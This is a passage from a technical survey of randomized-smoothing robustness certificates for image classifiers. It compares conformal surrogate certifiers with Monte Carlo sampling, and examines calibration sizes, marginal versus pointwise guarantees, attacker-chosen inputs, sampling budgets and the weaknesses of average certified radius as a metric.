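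4. Compute the residual rᵢ = q_A(xᵢ) − Lᵢ, which is large when the surrogate is too confident.
5. Sort the M residuals and set δ to the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − γ)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. If this residual is negative, set δ to 0.

With M = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, k is 951, so 49 of the residuals are larger than δ.

Proposition 1 of Park and colleagues states that, for a new input x from the same distribution, q_A(x) − δ is at most p_A(x) with probability at least 1 − β − γ. The proof uses the bound L and residual r that repeating steps 2 to 4 on the new input would give, though nobody has to run those steps.

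The M + 1 residuals are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new residual r is therefore equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in sorted order. It is among the k smallest with probability k/(M + 1), which is at least 1 − γ. When it is, r ≤ δ, so q_A(x) − δ ≤ L.

The Clopper–Pearson bound L exceeds the true probability of the surrogate's class with probability at most β. That true probability is never more than p_A, because p_A belongs to the most probable class. By the union bound, the chance that either step fails is at most β + γ. If neither fails,

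q_A(x) − δ ≤ L ≤ (probability of the surrogate's class) ≤ p_A(x).

The chain also covers a surrogate that picks the wrong class. If q_A − δ is above 1/2 and the chain holds, the surrogate's class has more than half the probability, so it must be the smoothed classifier's class.

The bound is somewhat conservative because the residuals include the sampling margin of the calibration runs. With the settings of the main comparison (10,000 noisy copies, β = 0.001 and γ = 0.249), even a perfect surrogate would get an offset of about 0.015 if every input had p_A = 0.8.

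### The error rate among certified inputs

Corollary 1.1 of Park and colleagues states that if q_A − δ > 1/2, then with probability at least 1 − β − γ the surrogate's class is the smoothed class, and the smoothed classifier keeps it throughout the radius. A reader could take this to mean that at most a share β + γ of the certificates are false. But the proof limits only the chance that an input is certified and the certificate is false. Among certified inputs, the limit is

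(β + γ) / (certified share).

In the main comparison, β + γ is 0.25. The surrogate's certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 33.91%, so it certifies at least that share of the inputs. The limit on the error among the certified inputs could therefore be as high as 0.25/0.34, or about 74%.

Other figures from the same experiment give a better limit. The surrogate's calibrated probability lies between 0.5 and 0.75 for 24.16% of the test inputs, and only 21% of these have the correct label. About 19% of the test set therefore has a certificate but a wrong label. This raises the certified share to at least 53% and lowers the limit to about 47%. The true error may be much lower, because some of the inputs on which the surrogate is too confident get no certificate. But certification favours inputs with a high q_A, which can result from an overestimate.

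Zargarbashi and colleagues state that their limit on false approvals is also joint, as a share of all inputs. They considered limiting the approval rate among flipped predictions instead. If a share ρ of predictions can flip, a limit of α on that rate is the same as a joint limit of αρ. They rejected this option because the calibration would then depend on ρ, and when ρ is small the estimate would depend on only a few inputs. Neither rate measures how likely an approval is to be wrong.

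A surrogate's failures among certified inputs can be limited if the user calibrates on similar inputs. For example, a user can decide in advance to consider only inputs with q_A of at least 0.7, for both calibration and certification. The remaining calibration inputs are still exchangeable with a new input that meets this condition, so β + γ limits the failures among such inputs. If δ is below 0.2, all such inputs get a certificate, so the limit applies to certified inputs, provided that calibration sets with a larger δ are rare. This leaves fewer inputs for calibration. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) covers the general problem, in which the selection may depend on the calibration and test data. It defines coverage conditional on an input being selected, and stricter versions that also condition on how many inputs, or exactly which ones, the rule selects.

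### How much calibration data a failure level needs

The offset is the k-th smallest of M residuals, so k cannot exceed M. This requires

M ≥ 1/γ − 1.

The surrogate needs a minimum number of calibration inputs, which grows in proportion to 1/γ. With fewer inputs, no finite offset meets the proof's conditions, and the surrogate can't certify anything. Lowering γ from 0.25 to 0.001 raises the minimum from 3 inputs to 999, whereas CERTIFY needs only 5 to 20 times as many votes for the same change in its failure probability.

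Suppose a user wants the surrogate to have the usual total failure probability of 0.001 and splits it equally, with β = γ = 0.0005. The user then needs at least 1,999 calibration inputs. With only 1,000, the bound would be the 1,001st smallest of 1,000 residuals, which does not exist. Park and colleagues have about 1,000 inputs, since they calibrate on a tenth of each test set.

An uneven split only just fits. If γ is 1/1,001, β can be about one in a million, and δ is the largest of the 1,000 residuals, so a single unusual input sets the offset for every future certificate.

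The minimum also does not measure how reliable the result is. The marginal guarantee averages over calibration sets, but a user normally draws only one. Coverage is the share of future inputs whose residual is at most δ. To find how coverage varies between calibration sets, we can replace each residual with the share of the population that has a smaller one. If there are no ties, the M residuals become M independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the k-th smallest, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and M + 1 − k.

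*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of coverage across calibration sets as γ(1 − γ)/(M + 2). For M = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. Coverage averages 95% and lies between 93.8% and 96.1% for nine in ten calibration sets. Nearly half of calibration sets give a failure rate above 5%.

| γ | Fewest calibration inputs | Offset when M = 1,000 | Failure rate for 90% of calibration sets |
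|---|---|---|---|
| 0.249 | 4 | 752nd smallest residual | 23% to 27% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 951st | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 991st | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 0.001 | 999 | 1,000th | 0.005% to 0.3% |
| 0.0005 | 1,999 | none | |

The failure rates in the table cover only the conformal step, not β. Their relative spread grows as γ shrinks. At γ = 0.001, one calibration set in twenty gives a failure rate more than three times the nominal level. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends 1,000 calibration inputs as enough for most purposes. That is reasonable for failure levels of 5% or 10%, but not for the 0.1% usual in smoothing.

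*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives a failure rate above the target. Choosing a larger offset controls the tail. With M = 1,000, taking the 962nd smallest residual instead of the 951st keeps the failure rate at or below 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets. The average failure rate then drops to 3.9%, so the stronger guarantee comes with a somewhat smaller radius. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) instead fixes the failure rate and the confidence, then computes the required calibration set size from the inverse of the Beta distribution.

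Measuring the failure rate on a test set adds a second source of variation. Given one calibration set, the number of failures among the test inputs is binomial. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that over many calibration sets it follows a Beta-binomial distribution. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, proves that for a given test size this distribution depends only on the nominal level and the size of the calibration set, and uses the result to recommend calibration sizes. With 1,000 calibration inputs, 9,000 test inputs and γ = 0.05, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 0.73 percentage points, compared with 0.69 from the calibration set alone. A measured rate of 5.7% is therefore consistent with a valid method. A larger test set would not remove the variation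 from the calibration set, so the researcher has to repeat the experiment with new calibration sets to check whether the method is valid.

The test inputs should also be separate from the calibration inputs. Park and colleagues compute δ on a tenth of the test set, then include that tenth when they report results. At γ = 0.249, 752 of the 1,000 calibration residuals lie within the offset however good the surrogate is, so testing on these inputs cannot show whether the calibration set was unlucky. The effect on certified accuracy is probably small, because the calibration fits only one number.

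Covering a whole test set at once is far harder for a surrogate than for CERTIFY. The largest of M calibration residuals is at least as large as all N test residuals with probability M/(M + N), because the largest of the M + N residuals is equally likely to be any of them. To cover 500 test inputs together with a failure probability of 0.001, the conformal step alone needs 499,500 calibration inputs.

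### Errors that persist

CERTIFY issues a false certificate because of an unlucky draw of noise, and a second run draws new noise. A user who runs it twice, keeps the smaller radius and abstains if the classes differ gets a false certificate with probability at most α², or one in a million for α = 0.001. A surrogate always returns the same class and radius for the same input, so repeating the run cannot reveal a false certificate. An attacker who has found an input with a false certificate can reuse it for as long as the surrogate and its offset stay in service.

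Matching the two failure levels at 0.25 does not match the harm that a failure can do, because the errors also differ in size. If CERTIFY uses 10,000 votes at α = 0.25 on an input with p_A = 0.8, its bound exceeds p_A in about a quarter of runs, but by more than 0.008 in fewer than one run in 200. The conformal proof limits how many of the surrogate's residuals exceed δ, but not by how much, so the surrogate could be wrong by 0.4 on some pictures.

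If CERTIFY draws fresh noise for each query, an attacker who submits the same input 1,000 times at α = 0.001 may have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate. Reusing one fixed set of noise for every query would prevent this, but errors would then persist, as they do for a surrogate. An attacker who learned the noise could also search for inputs on which it gives a wrong result. The pointwise guarantee would then no longer apply, because it assumes that the noise is independent of the input.

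Zargarbashi and colleagues draw fresh noise for each decision of their proxy and assume that the attacker chooses the perturbation without knowing that noise. An error on an input near the threshold may therefore not recur on the next query, but if nearly all noisy copies of a vulnerable input score above the threshold, the proxy wrongly approves it almost every time.

### Inputs that an attacker has changed

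A pointwise certificate works even when a deployed classifier receives an input x′ that an attacker may have moved from a clean input x. Suppose CERTIFY returns a class and a radius of 0.5 at x′, and the attacker can move an input by at most 0.3. The clean input then lies within the radius, so the smoothed classifier gives the same class at x, and the attack has not changed the prediction. The guarantee holds at every input, including one that an attacker has chosen, as long as the attacker cannot foresee the noise.

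A surrogate's guarantee does not carry over to x′. The proof assumes that the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, but an attacker can search for inputs on which the surrogate is too confident. The surrogate is an ordinary network that runs on the image without noise, so its output may change sharply when the input changes slightly, whereas the smoothed probabilities change slowly.

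For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and an attacker moves a clean image with p_A = 0.6 by a distance of 0.3. No rival class can have a smoothed probability above 0.64 at the new point, so the smoothing formula would give a rival class a radius of at most 0.17. But the attacker might find a point at that distance where the surrogate's probability for a rival class is 0.99. With an offset of 0.03, the surrogate's radius would then be 0.88. A user would conclude that the clean image, only 0.3 away, also belongs to the rival class.

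Even a true certificate at the clean image x does not protect the deployed system throughout the radius, because the certificate covers the smoothed classifier and the system returns the surrogate's class. The corollary shows that the two agree at x, but not that they agree at other points in the radius. Getting the certified protection at another such point x′ requires running the smoothed classifier there, which takes sampling again.

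Park and colleagues list the exchangeability assumption among their limitations, but they treat violations of it as a change in the input distribution and suggest monitoring or recalibration. Recalibration helps when a hospital buys a new scanner, but not against an attacker who picks inputs one at a time after calibration is finished.

Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring only the clean input to be exchangeable with the calibration set. They define risk over the pair of clean and received inputs, and tighten calibration to allow for the worst perturbation between them. Their marginal guarantee therefore holds when an attacker perturbs every input, provided the attacker does not also control which clean inputs arrive.

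### Are marginal guarantees enough?

Zargarbashi and colleagues argue that computing a full certificate for every input is often wasteful, since most inputs are clean and it is easy to collect unlabelled calibration data. They consider a marginal guarantee suitable for auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness, running high-volume content pipelines and deciding when to compute a full certificate.

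For auditing, the argument is sound. Someone who wants to know what share of a million images a classifier handles robustly needs an average, not a verdict on each image. If a surrogate certifies 60% of clean images and its marginal failure level is 5%, the true share is at least 55%, apart from the variation between calibration sets. Monitoring is similar, because a monthly fall in the certified share is informative even if some certificates are false. But a shift in the inputs also weakens the calibration, so the user should check a few recent inputs with the full certificate. In a content pipeline where every mistake does about the same harm, the expected harm depends only on the average failure rate.

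The argument is weaker for security, because an attacker can choose which inputs to attack. Suppose attackers alter 1% of inputs and α = 0.05. If they choose these inputs at random, successful attacks that the proxy also approves make up at most 0.05% of all traffic. But the guarantee allows 5% of inputs to be vulnerable every time. Attackers who can recognise those inputs could attack only them, and then the full 1% would succeed.

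Uneven failure can also do harm without an attacker. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) warns that a marginal guarantee allows failure rates to differ widely between subpopulations, with serious consequences in high-stakes decisions. For example, predictions of how strongly drug candidates bind can satisfy the guarantee while understating the uncertainty for some candidates. The paper proposes guarantees that are stronger than marginal but weaker than fully conditional, and that hold over a chosen class of groups or functions.

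The simplest version for certificates sets a separate threshold for each predicted class, which Zargarbashi and colleagues mention as a remedy. It needs enough calibration inputs in every class, so with ImageNet's thousand classes, a surrogate would need at least 19,000 inputs for γ = 0.05 and 999,000 for γ = 0.001.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to how researchers present certificates. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, so even an input that an attacker has already altered can have one. But a user who hears "guarantee" may feel safe and neglect other defences. This criticism applies even to deterministic certificates, and a stricter α does not answer it. A marginal guarantee makes the misunderstanding more likely, because researchers call a single input "certified" when the limit on failure probability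 applies only to an average.

Running the full certificate when the proxy rejects an input recovers certificates that the proxy missed, but the guarantee remains marginal because the proxy's approvals are never checked. A user who needs a pointwise guarantee can instead abstain when the proxy rejects an input and run the full certificate when it approves, so that every certificate comes from the full procedure. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, where the proxy approves 56% of inputs, this would avoid running the full certificate on the other 44%, but would lose any certificates those inputs could have had.

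## Experiments that change only the budget or the failure level

To measure the effect of a larger budget n or a looser failure level α, researchers can keep the same classifier and change only that setting. The size of the effect depends on how many images have nearly unanimous votes and how many lie close to a threshold.

### The sweeps of 2019

Cohen and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind on an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, using 500 validation images. They plotted certified accuracy against radius for several sample sizes n at a failure level of α = 0.001, and then for several values of α at n = 100,000. They concluded that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to α. The curve ends at a smaller radius when n is smaller, because the largest radius that can be certified is 0.95 with n = 100,000 but only 0.38 with n = 100.

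Cohen and colleagues projected the results of their sweep over n. They always classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, then computed the Clopper–Pearson bound as if a different n had produced the same vote shares. This saves compute, but it gives wrong results near the largest radius that a small n can certify. For an image with p_A = 0.99 and n = 100, the projection assumes 99 votes and gives a radius of 1.35σ. In a real run, all 100 votes agree with probability 37%, and the radius is then 1.50σ.

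They also ran PREDICT, the procedure that returns a class without a radius, at three budgets. It labeled 65% of images correctly with 100 votes, 68% with 1,000 and 69% with 10,000, while abstentions fell from 12% to 4% and then 1%. The share of wrong labels rose from 23% to 30%, so most of the images that gained an answer got a wrong one. A measure that ignores labels, such as the certified ratio, can therefore change more with the budget than accuracy does, even at radius 0.

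### One classifier at five budgets

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) swept the sampling budget with real votes in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. They propose a way to vary the budget between images and compare it with ordinary sampling at many fixed budgets. The table gives their results for ordinary sampling on 500 ImageNet images, with one classifier at σ = 1.0.

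| Votes | Ceiling | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 | At 3.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,400 | 3.39 | 41.0% | 32.2% | 24.0% | 16.2% | 0.0% | 0.903 |
| 26,000 | 3.46 | 41.0% | 32.6% | 24.0% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 0.917 |
| 32,600 | 3.53 | 41.0% | 32.6% | 24.0% | 16.8% | 13.4% | 0.927 |
| 67,400 | 3.71 | 41.2% | 32.6% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 13.4% | 0.959 |
| 104,200 | 3.82 | 41.4% | 32.6% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 13.4% | 0.976 |

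Chen and colleagues give no value for α. In their results at radius 3.5, sampling certifies no images with 26,000 votes and 13.4% of them with 32,600, so α must lie between about 0.0005 and 0.0024. The ceilings in the table assume the usual value of 0.001.

Using five times as many votes changes the accuracy at radius 0 by 0.4 points, or two of the 500 images, and doesn't change it at radius 2.0. At radius 3.5, the accuracy rises from zero to its final value as soon as the largest certifiable radius exceeds 3.5.

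The average radius rises steadily, by 8% in all, and most of the rise comes from a small group of images. With up to 500,000 votes, Chen and colleagues still certify 13.4% of the images at radius 4.0, so the votes for these images are almost always unanimous. The radius for these images rises with the ceiling, which increases by 0.44 across the table. This adds 0.134 × 0.44 = 0.059 to the average, out of a total gain of 0.073.

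Away from the ceiling, the change in certified accuracy is roughly the shift in radius times the slope of the accuracy curve. This classifier's certified accuracy falls by about ten points per unit of radius between radii 0.5 and 1.0. For an image with p_A = 0.8, whose true radius is 0.84, cutting the votes from 100,000 to 1,000 shortens the certified radius by about 0.13. The cut should therefore lower certified accuracy near that radius by little more than one point.

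The same reasoning explains why the accuracy in the 2019 sweep hardly depended on α. With 100,000 votes, raising α from 0.001 to 0.25 increases the radius of such an image by 0.011σ, which raises accuracy here by about a tenth of a point. With 1,000 votes, the same change in α raises accuracy by about one point. The average radius is more sensitive to α, even at 100,000 votes. The ceiling rises from 3.81σ to 4.19σ, so the 13.4% of images at the ceiling alone add 0.05 to the average.

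Small changes in α have little effect when the sampling budget is large. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose a noise level for each image and must certify both that choice and the classification. They give each certificate α/2 and describe the effect as negligible. With 100,000 votes, halving α from 0.001 lowers the largest certifiable radius by 0.02σ.

### Why the average radius is a poor yardstick

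Training methods for smoothing have commonly been ranked by average certified radius, which counts a radius of zero for every image that a method misclassifies or abstains on. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the model and claimed the best results to date, and seven of those ten relied on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

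Their main theorem states that a classifier that always returns the same class can reach any average radius, given enough votes. Suppose there are K classes and the classifier always returns the most common one. At least 1/K of the images belong to that class. The votes are always unanimous, so each of these images gets the ceiling radius, and the average is at least

(σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This grows without limit as n grows. To exceed an average of M, the classifier needs more than ln(1/α) / ln(1/Φ(MK/σ)) votes. (The printed proof has this fraction upside down, but the theorem stands.)

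The average radius grows very slowly with the number of votes. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, an average radius of 0.5 requires 24 million votes and an average of 1.0 requires about 10²⁴. The result is still troubling at ordinary budgets, because with 100,000 votes the constant classifier gets an average radius of 0.38 on CIFAR-10, while a classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on noisy images gets 0.534.

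The ranking of two classifiers can also change with the budget. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one that has p_A = 0.9 on every image. Their example uses two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The last row extends it to the standard budget.

| Votes | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
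| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

At the standard budget the constant classifier wins easily, although it misclassifies half of the images. This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, about the same gain as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a training method could raise the average radius just by neglecting hard images. Partway through training on CIFAR-10, they discarded the images with low p_A. They showed the network the remaining images with larger radii more often, and replaced random noise with noise of the same length that made the network err. At σ = 1.0, they discarded 42% of the training images. The average radius reached 0.844, against 0.815 for the best earlier method, but accuracy at radius 0 was 42.0%, against 51.5% for ordinary training on noisy images. At σ = 0.25 and 0.5, they beat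 the best earlier method by only 0.002 to 0.003, about as much as repeated runs varied. On ImageNet, a similar recipe achieved between 85% and 97% of earlier methods' improvement.

A user who needs large radii may still prefer such a classifier. At σ = 1.0 and radius 2.5, it certifies 16.1% of CIFAR-10 images, while an ordinarily trained one certifies 2.3%. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii. But the average does not show the loss on hard images. The average also favours large sampling budgets over surrogates, because a surrogate's offset caps the radius of even the easiest image.

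### Reporting the distribution of p_A

When n and α are fixed, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, with the best σ for each. When n or α varies, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A across the test set, where p_A is the vote share of the correct label in a run of 100,000 votes. A reader can then work out the certified accuracy for another budget without running the network:

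1. Choose a radius r, a budget n and a failure level α.
2. Find the smallest vote share whose Clopper–Pearson bound gives a radius of at least r.
3. Look up the share of images with p_A at or above this value.

For noise level σ = 1, radius r = 0.5, n = 100 samples and failure level α = 0.01, the smallest vote share that certifies an image is 0.81. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, 31.6% of images reach this share, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%. A reader can also reverse these steps to recover the distribution of vote shares from a published accuracy curve.

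If one classifier has more images than another above every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1, it is better at every budget. In many pairs, neither classifier leads at every value. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained in the ordinary way on noisy images has the most images above any threshold between 0.5 and about 0.65, but other methods overtake it at higher thresholds.

The conversion has the same weakness as the 2019 projection, since it assumes that each image gets exactly its expected number of votes. A better estimate averages, over all images, the probability that an image gets enough votes:

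P(Binomial(n, p_A) ≥ k),

where k is the smallest count that certifies radius r. With n = 100 and α = 0.001, certifying 1.4σ takes all 100 votes. An image with p_A = 0.99 succeeds 37% of the time and one with p_A = 0.999 succeeds 90% of the time. The simple conversion counts the image with p_A = 0.99 as a certain failure.

The distribution from a run with 100,000 votes per image also cannot predict results for a million votes, because an image with unanimous votes could have a p_A as low as 0.99993 at α = 0.001.

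A larger problem arises when two methods estimate p_A differently. CERTIFY and a surrogate that imitates the same base classifier share one distribution of p_A, so publishing it cannot distinguish them. They differ in how far their lower bounds fall below p_A. Comparing them requires setting each method's bound beside the p_A from a long run, image by image. If the surrogate's own predictions were plotted as p_A, an overconfident surrogate would look better than an accurate one. Methods that average scores have different probabilities, and the certificates of ProxC and LipNeXt do not include a p_A.

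### A hundred times fewer samples

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, argue that much smaller budgets are enough. They used Cohen and colleagues' released classifiers to certify 500 images from each dataset at α = 0.001, and measured the average radius at budgets of 25 votes or more.

| Votes | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | Share of the largest budget's radius | ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | Share of the largest budget's radius |
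|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.119 | 24% | 0.189 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.276 | 55% | 0.425 | 49% |
| 250 | 0.354 | 71% | 0.537 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.430 | 86% | 0.663 | 76% |
| Largest budget | 0.501 | | 0.875 | |

The largest budget is 10,000 votes for CIFAR-10 and probably 100,000 for ImageNet. The ImageNet budget is printed as 10,000 in the results but as 100,000 in the accompanying text, and the averages nearly match those that Sun and colleagues report for 100,000 votes.

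According to the abstract, using one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples reduces the radius by about 20%. The measurements support this only for one order of magnitude. Across the four CIFAR-10 classifiers, using ten times fewer samples reduced the average radius by 13% to 19%, and using a hundred times fewer reduced it by 45% to 49%. On ImageNet, going from the largest budget to 100 samples reduced it by 51% to 56%. The guarantee at each image stays the same, and only the radius and the share of images certified at large radii fall.

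Seferis and colleagues also derive a formula for the loss by replacing the Clopper–Pearson bound with its normal approximation and Φ⁻¹ with a simple approximation built from powers. The relative loss in radius is then about 1.64z/√n, where z is again 3.09 for α = 0.001. This gives 16% for 1,000 votes and 51% for 100, close to the measurements. For 25 votes it gives 101%, although nearly a quarter of the radius actually remains.

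The derivation treats the relative loss as constant for p_A above 0.8. By its own expression for the loss, this is roughly true up to 0.99, but the loss is nearly twice as large at 0.999 and grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. The formula is therefore least reliable for the easy images that contribute most to the average.

A similar derivation assumes that p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and bounds the loss of certified accuracy by z/√n. Real classifiers have many images with p_A close to 1, so the loss can far exceed the bound. For 26,000 votes the bound is 1.9 points, but the loss at radius 3.5 in the ImageNet sweep above is at least 13.4 points.

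The formulas are still useful for planning. A user can run 100 votes, estimate how much radius a larger run would add, and decide whether the gain justifies the extra computation. The estimate is not a certificate, so the user would need to certify the larger radius with fresh votes.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that p_A is evenly spread and repeats the claim that two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples suffice with minimal loss. The 2024 measurements hardly support "minimal". Using fewer samples matters more here, though, because each vote requires a large model to write an answer about a noisy image and a second model to judge, for example, whether the answer is harmful.

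The judge's errors limit the certified radius, however large the sampling budget. If the judge is wrong about 5% of answers, a model that always answers harmlessly still gets only about 95% of the votes, so its radius levels off near 1.64σ. Seferis and colleagues correct for this by raising a lower bound q to (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the judge's assumed error rate. With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the bound becomes 0.944. The correction is safe only if ε is no larger than the true error rate, so a user who knows only an upper limit on that rate should keep the uncorrected bound.

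### Budgets that depend on the input

Chen and colleagues allocate more votes to the images where extra votes increase the radius most. The user sets a maximum budget and the largest acceptable loss of radius. A precomputed list gives the smallest n that keeps the loss within this limit for each possible vote share. For each image, the method draws a pilot sample of 1% of the maximum budget, computes a confidence interval for p_A, looks up the budget at both ends of the interval, and uses the larger one. Images near the ceiling get the most votes, and images whose p_A is clearly below 1/2 get none beyond the pilot.

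On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, with a maximum of 100,000 votes and a permitted loss of 0.05, the input-specific method used 25,987 votes per image on average. Certifying 500 images took 250 minutes instead of 962. The average radius was 0.958 with input-specific budgets and 0.917 with ordinary sampling at 26,000 votes for every image. Ordinary sampling at that budget lost up to 0.35 of the radius on single images.

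Input-specific budgets raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower it at small ones. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, with the same maximum and permitted loss in radius, their certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49.4%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary sampling with the same average number of votes. A loss of 0.05 is a large part of a small radius. The user can instead limit the loss to a percentage of the radius, but this saves fewer votes. At σ = 1.0 on ImageNet, a limit of 1% still required 67,207 votes per image.

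The choice of test radius can strongly affect a comparison. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, with a maximum of 500,000 votes, input-specific budgets and ordinary sampling both used about 144,000 votes per image. Their accuracy was the same at radius 0 and differed by 0.6 points at radius 1.0. At radius 2.0, input-specific budgets certified 29.8% of images and ordinary sampling certified none. This radius happens to fall between the largest radii the two methods can certify at α = 0.001, which are about 2.05 and 1.95 respectively. At radius 1.9, most of the gap would disappear.

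The method also reuses the pilot votes in the final count, which the Clopper–Pearson guarantee does not strictly cover. Discarding them would require 1,000 more votes per image at the smaller maximum, or about 4% of the average number of votes at σ = 1.0.

Voráček uses fewer votes by testing a single radius r. The user sets two error limits, α for wrongly calling an image robust and β for wrongly calling it not robust. Sampling continues until the confidence sequence's interval for p_A lies entirely above or below Φ(r/σ). When n is fixed at 100,000, the user doesn't choose β, and for most images β is far smaller than necessary.

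The saving depends on how close p_A is to the threshold, which is 0.841 when r = σ. At α = 0.001, the betting version of the sequence usually needs fewer than 100 votes for an image with p_A = 0.99, but about 44,000 for one with p_A = 0.85. If the user caps the budget, the method has to abstain on the images closest to the threshold. Drawing an accuracy curve also requires a separate test at every radius.

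### Spacing the budgets and choosing the radii

Budgets in a sweep should grow by a constant factor. Equal steps would waste most of the work, because adding 10,000 votes raises the largest certifiable radius by 1.7σ when starting from 100 votes but by only 0.03σ when starting from 90,000.

Tenfold steps in the number of votes are too coarse to find where a surrogate and sampling perform equally well, because the ceiling jumps from 2.46σ at 1,000 votes to 3.20σ at 10,000. Adding a step at 3,000 votes, where the ceiling is 2.83σ, halves the gap. Steps of about a factor of three are therefore reasonable, with finer steps where the accuracy curves cross.

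The smallest budget should be low enough to compare with methods that need 1 to 51 runs. At α = 0.001, an image needs at least 10 votes to get a certificate, and 30 votes can certify a radius of at most 0.82σ, so 30 is a sensible start. Budgets above 100,000 votes matter only to users who need radii beyond 3.8σ.

Testing several sampling budgets needs no more samples than testing the largest one. A researcher can save the votes for each image in the order they arrive and compute the bound from the first 30, the first 100 and so on, using observed rather than projected counts. Each bound is valid at its own sample size n, provided the researcher does not afterwards pick the n that gives the best result for each image.

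The test radii should include 0, where the budget has little effect, and one or two values such as 0.5σ and σ, which every budget above about 50 votes can reach. They should also include a radius just below each budget's ceiling, where budgets differ most. Printing the ceiling beside each row lets the reader see whether a zero comes from fragile images or only from too small an n. If two methods have different ceilings, a single test radius between them can create a gap of 30 points, so the comparison also needs a radius below both.

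Experiments should certify the same images at every budget. With 500 images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is larger than most budget effects at small radii. Counting how many images gain or lose a certificate between two budgets removes most of this error.

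## Trials of surrogates against Monte Carlo smoothing

A trial of a surrogate should check both how many inputs it certifies and whether its radii are too large. The published trials mostly measure the number of certified inputs.

### Accelerated Smoothing

In 2024, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested surrogates with 20, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10. Their method still needs some sampling, because the base classifier chooses the class by voting on 100 noisy copies of the input. The surrogate supplies the radius only if its own top class matches that choice. The results below are for the smallest surrogate at σ = 0.5.

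| Method | Accuracy at radius 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | Average radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 100,000 votes | 54.9% | 42.7% | 32.4% | 21.9% | 8.0% | 0.524 | 11,462 ms |
| Sampling, 100 votes | 44.0% | 30.8% | 15.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.275 | 39 ms |
| Surrogate | 52.0% | 43.1% | 33.0% | 22.1% | 5.5% | 0.494 | 18 ms |

The surrogate stays within three points of the full sampling run at every radius and is about 600 times faster. Bhardwaj and colleagues contrast this with the 100-vote baseline, whose accuracy soon drops to zero. That drop occurs because 100 votes, even if unanimous, cannot certify a radius above 0.75 at this noise level. With 1,000 votes, the maximum would have been 1.23, and sampling took 129 ms per image in their timings.

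The surrogate's radii often differ from the sampled ones on individual images, even though the accuracy curves agree well. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the two radii for each image, counting only images where both were above 0.25. The surrogate's radius was larger on 18.7% to 22.9% of the whole test set, depending on the surrogate and the noise level, and smaller on 26.7% to 35.6%. The surrogate therefore gave the larger radius on between a third and nearly half of the images counted. The accuracy curves still agree because they only count how many images are above a threshold, so errors in the two directions largely cancel.

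Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a radius above the sampled one need not be false, since sampling underestimates the true radius, but this can explain only small differences. With 100,000 votes, the sampled radius falls short of the true one by about 0.01 for typical images in this group, whereas the surrogate's radius exceeded the sampled one by an average of between 0.12 and 0.21. Most of these certified radii must therefore be larger than the true radius. A failure rate near 20% would be unacceptable to a user who wanted the usual failure level of 0.001.

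Noise in the training targets does not explain the surrogates' errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues sampled 50 images 50 times each, and the vote count for a class typically varied by fewer than 80 votes in 100,000. The surrogates had accurate targets but predicted them poorly on new images, and the method does not correct for these errors.

### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which Lin and colleagues published in April 2026, has much higher reported accuracy. It needs no surrogate training and no noisy training of the base classifier. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

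| Method | Base classifier's training | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 100,000 votes | without noise | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 9.8 s |
| Sampling, 100,000 votes | with noise | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 s |
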